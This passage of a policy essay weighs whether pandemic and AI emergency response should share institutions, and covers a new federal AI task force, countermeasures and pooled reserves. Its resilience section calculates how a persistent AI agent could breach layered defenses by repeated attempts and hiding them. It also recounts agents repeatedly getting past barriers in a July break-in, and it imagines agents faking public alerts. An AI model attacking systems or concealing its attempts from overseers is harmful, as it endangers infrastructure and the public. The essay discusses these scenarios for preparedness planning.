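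The Force cannot punish a company that reports late, although some Force members run agencies that can investigate and sue. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and deal with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. None of these steps created a new legal duty for AI developers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to report breaches.

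Of the items on Wasil's list, the Force does well on coordination and access to the president, who will receive its findings, but its announced tasks do not include drills. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorized it. The history of the pandemic office suggests that authorization would help less than she might hope, but it would make it harder for a president to close the Force quietly after the 120 days.

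A more lasting problem is that the Force has to promote AI as well as make it safe. Trump wants it to keep America ahead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A pandemic office isn't expected to promote pathogens. The closest precedent may be the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of that conflict. AI is a valuable product as well as a hazard, and this is a better reason for an independent AI safety body than any difference between an AI model and a virus.

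Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the companies to form a self-regulatory organization instead, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, he warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. The stockbrokers' body has thousands of members, and its board includes public-interest directors. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, says that officials will not simply take companies at their word. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to check.

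### Which functions can be shared

An emergency body does several different jobs, and the hazard matters much more for some of them than for others.

| Function | What one body could share | What depends on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A duty office that is always open and can reach ministers | What staff look for: patients and virus samples, or intrusions and developers' records |
| Command | An agreed chain of authority, crisis rooms, links to local government | Which experts advise, and which legal powers apply |
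| Exercises | Organizers, and a system for acting on the lessons | The scenario and most participants |
| Stockpiles | Food, fuel, generators | Vaccines and masks, or offline backups and spare equipment |
| Public communication | Alert systems, spokespeople, translators | The advice itself |
| Countermeasures | Funding and emergency purchasing | Nearly everything else |
| Prevention | Very little | Rules for laboratories and farms, or for training and releasing models |

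Command is the easiest function to share. If an AI-assisted attack cuts power to a city, residents need water, heating and working hospitals, and emergency managers already know how to organize these after a storm. They would need AI experts to tell them whether the attack was likely to continue, just as they need epidemiologists in an outbreak.

Warning systems for pandemics and AI can share only the last step, alerting ministers. The same duty officer can report a new influenza strain or a runaway AI agent, but different people have to detect them, and the evidence of an AI incident is often in a company's files.

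Shared communication systems carry an added risk in an AI emergency because an AI agent, unlike a pandemic virus, might disable the network that carries public warnings or send out convincing false ones. Officials would need a way to prove that a message was real and a way to reach people without the internet, such as radio. Both would also be useful in a flood or a war.

The main American law on health emergencies is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. Stockpiles are expensive enough for pandemic and AI risks to compete for funding. Center Forward (2024) cites an official estimate that the country needed $79.5 billion for medical countermeasures in 2023–2027 and was on course to fall $46.4 billion short, or about 58 percent. The shortfall would grow if the same budget had to cover AI defenses.

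### Vaccines, patches and withdrawn models

A vaccine trains the immune system to recognize features that nearly every copy of a virus has in common, so one product can work against billions of copies at once. It can also protect people who never receive it. Suppose each case infects three others when nobody is immune, and a vaccine blocks 90 percent of infections. If c is the share of people vaccinated, the outbreak shrinks when

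3 × (1 − 0.9c) < 1

which means that c has to exceed about 74 percent. Above that level, outbreaks die out and most unvaccinated people are protected too.

A software patch usually doesn't protect those who go without it. If 99 percent of 1,000 organizations repair a flaw, the other 10 remain exposed, and an AI agent that searches for weak targets can still find them. Patches do give unpatched computers some protection against a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next, because patched computers block some of its routes.

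AI countermeasures, however, can be much quicker than vaccines. Britain authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, almost 11 months after researchers published the virus's genome. Factories and clinics then needed many months to make and deliver enough doses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every user within hours. The U.S. government did much the same when it shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026.

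None of this works once a model's weights have been published or stolen, because the developer cannot recall them. Vaccination, by contrast, works without the cooperation of whoever released the virus.

Withdrawing a model also hurts those who use it properly. Doctors or power engineers who had come to rely on it could lose something essential, whereas widespread vaccination takes nothing essential away from a hospital. Emergency planners should therefore find out which essential services depend on a particular model and make sure they can manage for a few days without it. Otherwise officials may hesitate to switch off a dangerous model for fear of the damage.

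Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done. Staff still have to cancel stolen passwords, remove hidden programs and restore damaged files, in whatever combination the incident requires. Pandemic planners can prepare for families of related viruses, but nobody has a general remedy for AI incidents.

### Resilience against a persistent attacker

If countermeasures are uncertain, a government can try to make society better at absorbing harm of any kind. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the 2023 extinction statement, and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They doubt that governments can confine dangerous abilities to a few companies, and think that trying would make society fragile, because a failure at one of those companies could affect everyone.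 They prefer defenses closer to the harm, such as better computer security, stronger biosecurity and early warning.

This approach is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The Trump administration, which opposes most AI regulation, has accepted part of it. A June 2026 executive order called for officials and companies to modernize government and private computer systems and better protect them against outside threats, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

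Someone who accepts Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI would reply that resilience suits hazards that do not fight back. A simple calculation shows what persistence can do. Suppose a power company has three independent barriers, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all three fail at once is

0.1³ = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, which is reassuring for a hazard that strikes once. An agent that can make 1,000 independent attempts gets through with probability

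1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

The agent would do better still if it learned from its failures. But if the company notices the attempts and cuts the agent off after the tenth, its chance of success is only about 1 percent. Resilience against an adversary therefore depends heavily on detection, and the reply works only if AI systems become able to hide their attempts or make them faster than people can react.

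Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as limiting what each system may do and monitoring it. The July break-in supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI's agents got past several barriers by trying again and again, but Hugging Face shut them out within days and recovered. That outcome is somewhat reassuring about today's agents but is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

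Relying on resilience also means assuming that society will survive the first failure and can learn from it. That is a reasonable assumption for most misuse of AI and most pandemics. But a government cannot count on recovering from a permanent loss of control over AI, or from an engineered pathogen capable of killing most people, so if it takes either risk seriously it has to spend part of its money on prevention.

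### Shared reserves and neglected hazards

Pooling can save a lot of money. Suppose a pandemic and an AI emergency each occur in 10 percent of years, independently of each other, and each requires 500 people to run telephone lines, transport and supplies. Two separate reserves need 1,000 people. One shared reserve of 500 is enough except when both emergencies happen in the same year, which has a probability of

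0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent

A joint office saves less if AI and pandemic emergencies tend to coincide, for example because attackers use AI against hospitals during an outbreak. It saves nothing on specialists, since a virologist cannot take over from someone who analyses computer intrusions. In a joint office of 20 people, each field might have only a handful of experts, and a director from one field could easily misjudge the other.

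An office that covers several hazards can also neglect one when another dominates the government's attention. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, when terrorism was the government's main concern. Critics saw the agency's loss of status and experienced staff as one reason for its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Congress strengthened the agency again the following year. In late 2026, AI has the attention of the vice president and the defense secretary, who both sit on the Super Intelligence Force. If one office handled both AI and pandemics, pandemic planners would probably struggle to get senior officials' attention.

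But separate institutions do not prevent neglect either. The pandemic office had lost all its staff more than a year before the Force existed, so AI did not displace it. Budgets that officials cannot quietly move, and a named person who must answer to Congress for each risk, would protect both fields more than the number of offices would.

The best arrangement is probably a shared emergency command and a joint risk assessment, with separate specialist teams and budgets for prevention and countermeasures. Emergency managers would run the response, and the specialists would explain the threat to them. Where AI assists biology, the specialists can work together, as they do in Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

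Such an arrangement works only if everyone knows beforehand who is in charge. In March 2020, two months after the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, the White House moved leadership of the federal response from the health department to FEMA, and staff had to work out new procedures while infections were rising. In an AI emergency that begins in a company's computers and then hits a hospital, officials would also have to settle who leads, possibly within hours. The drills Wasil proposes would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they already agree.
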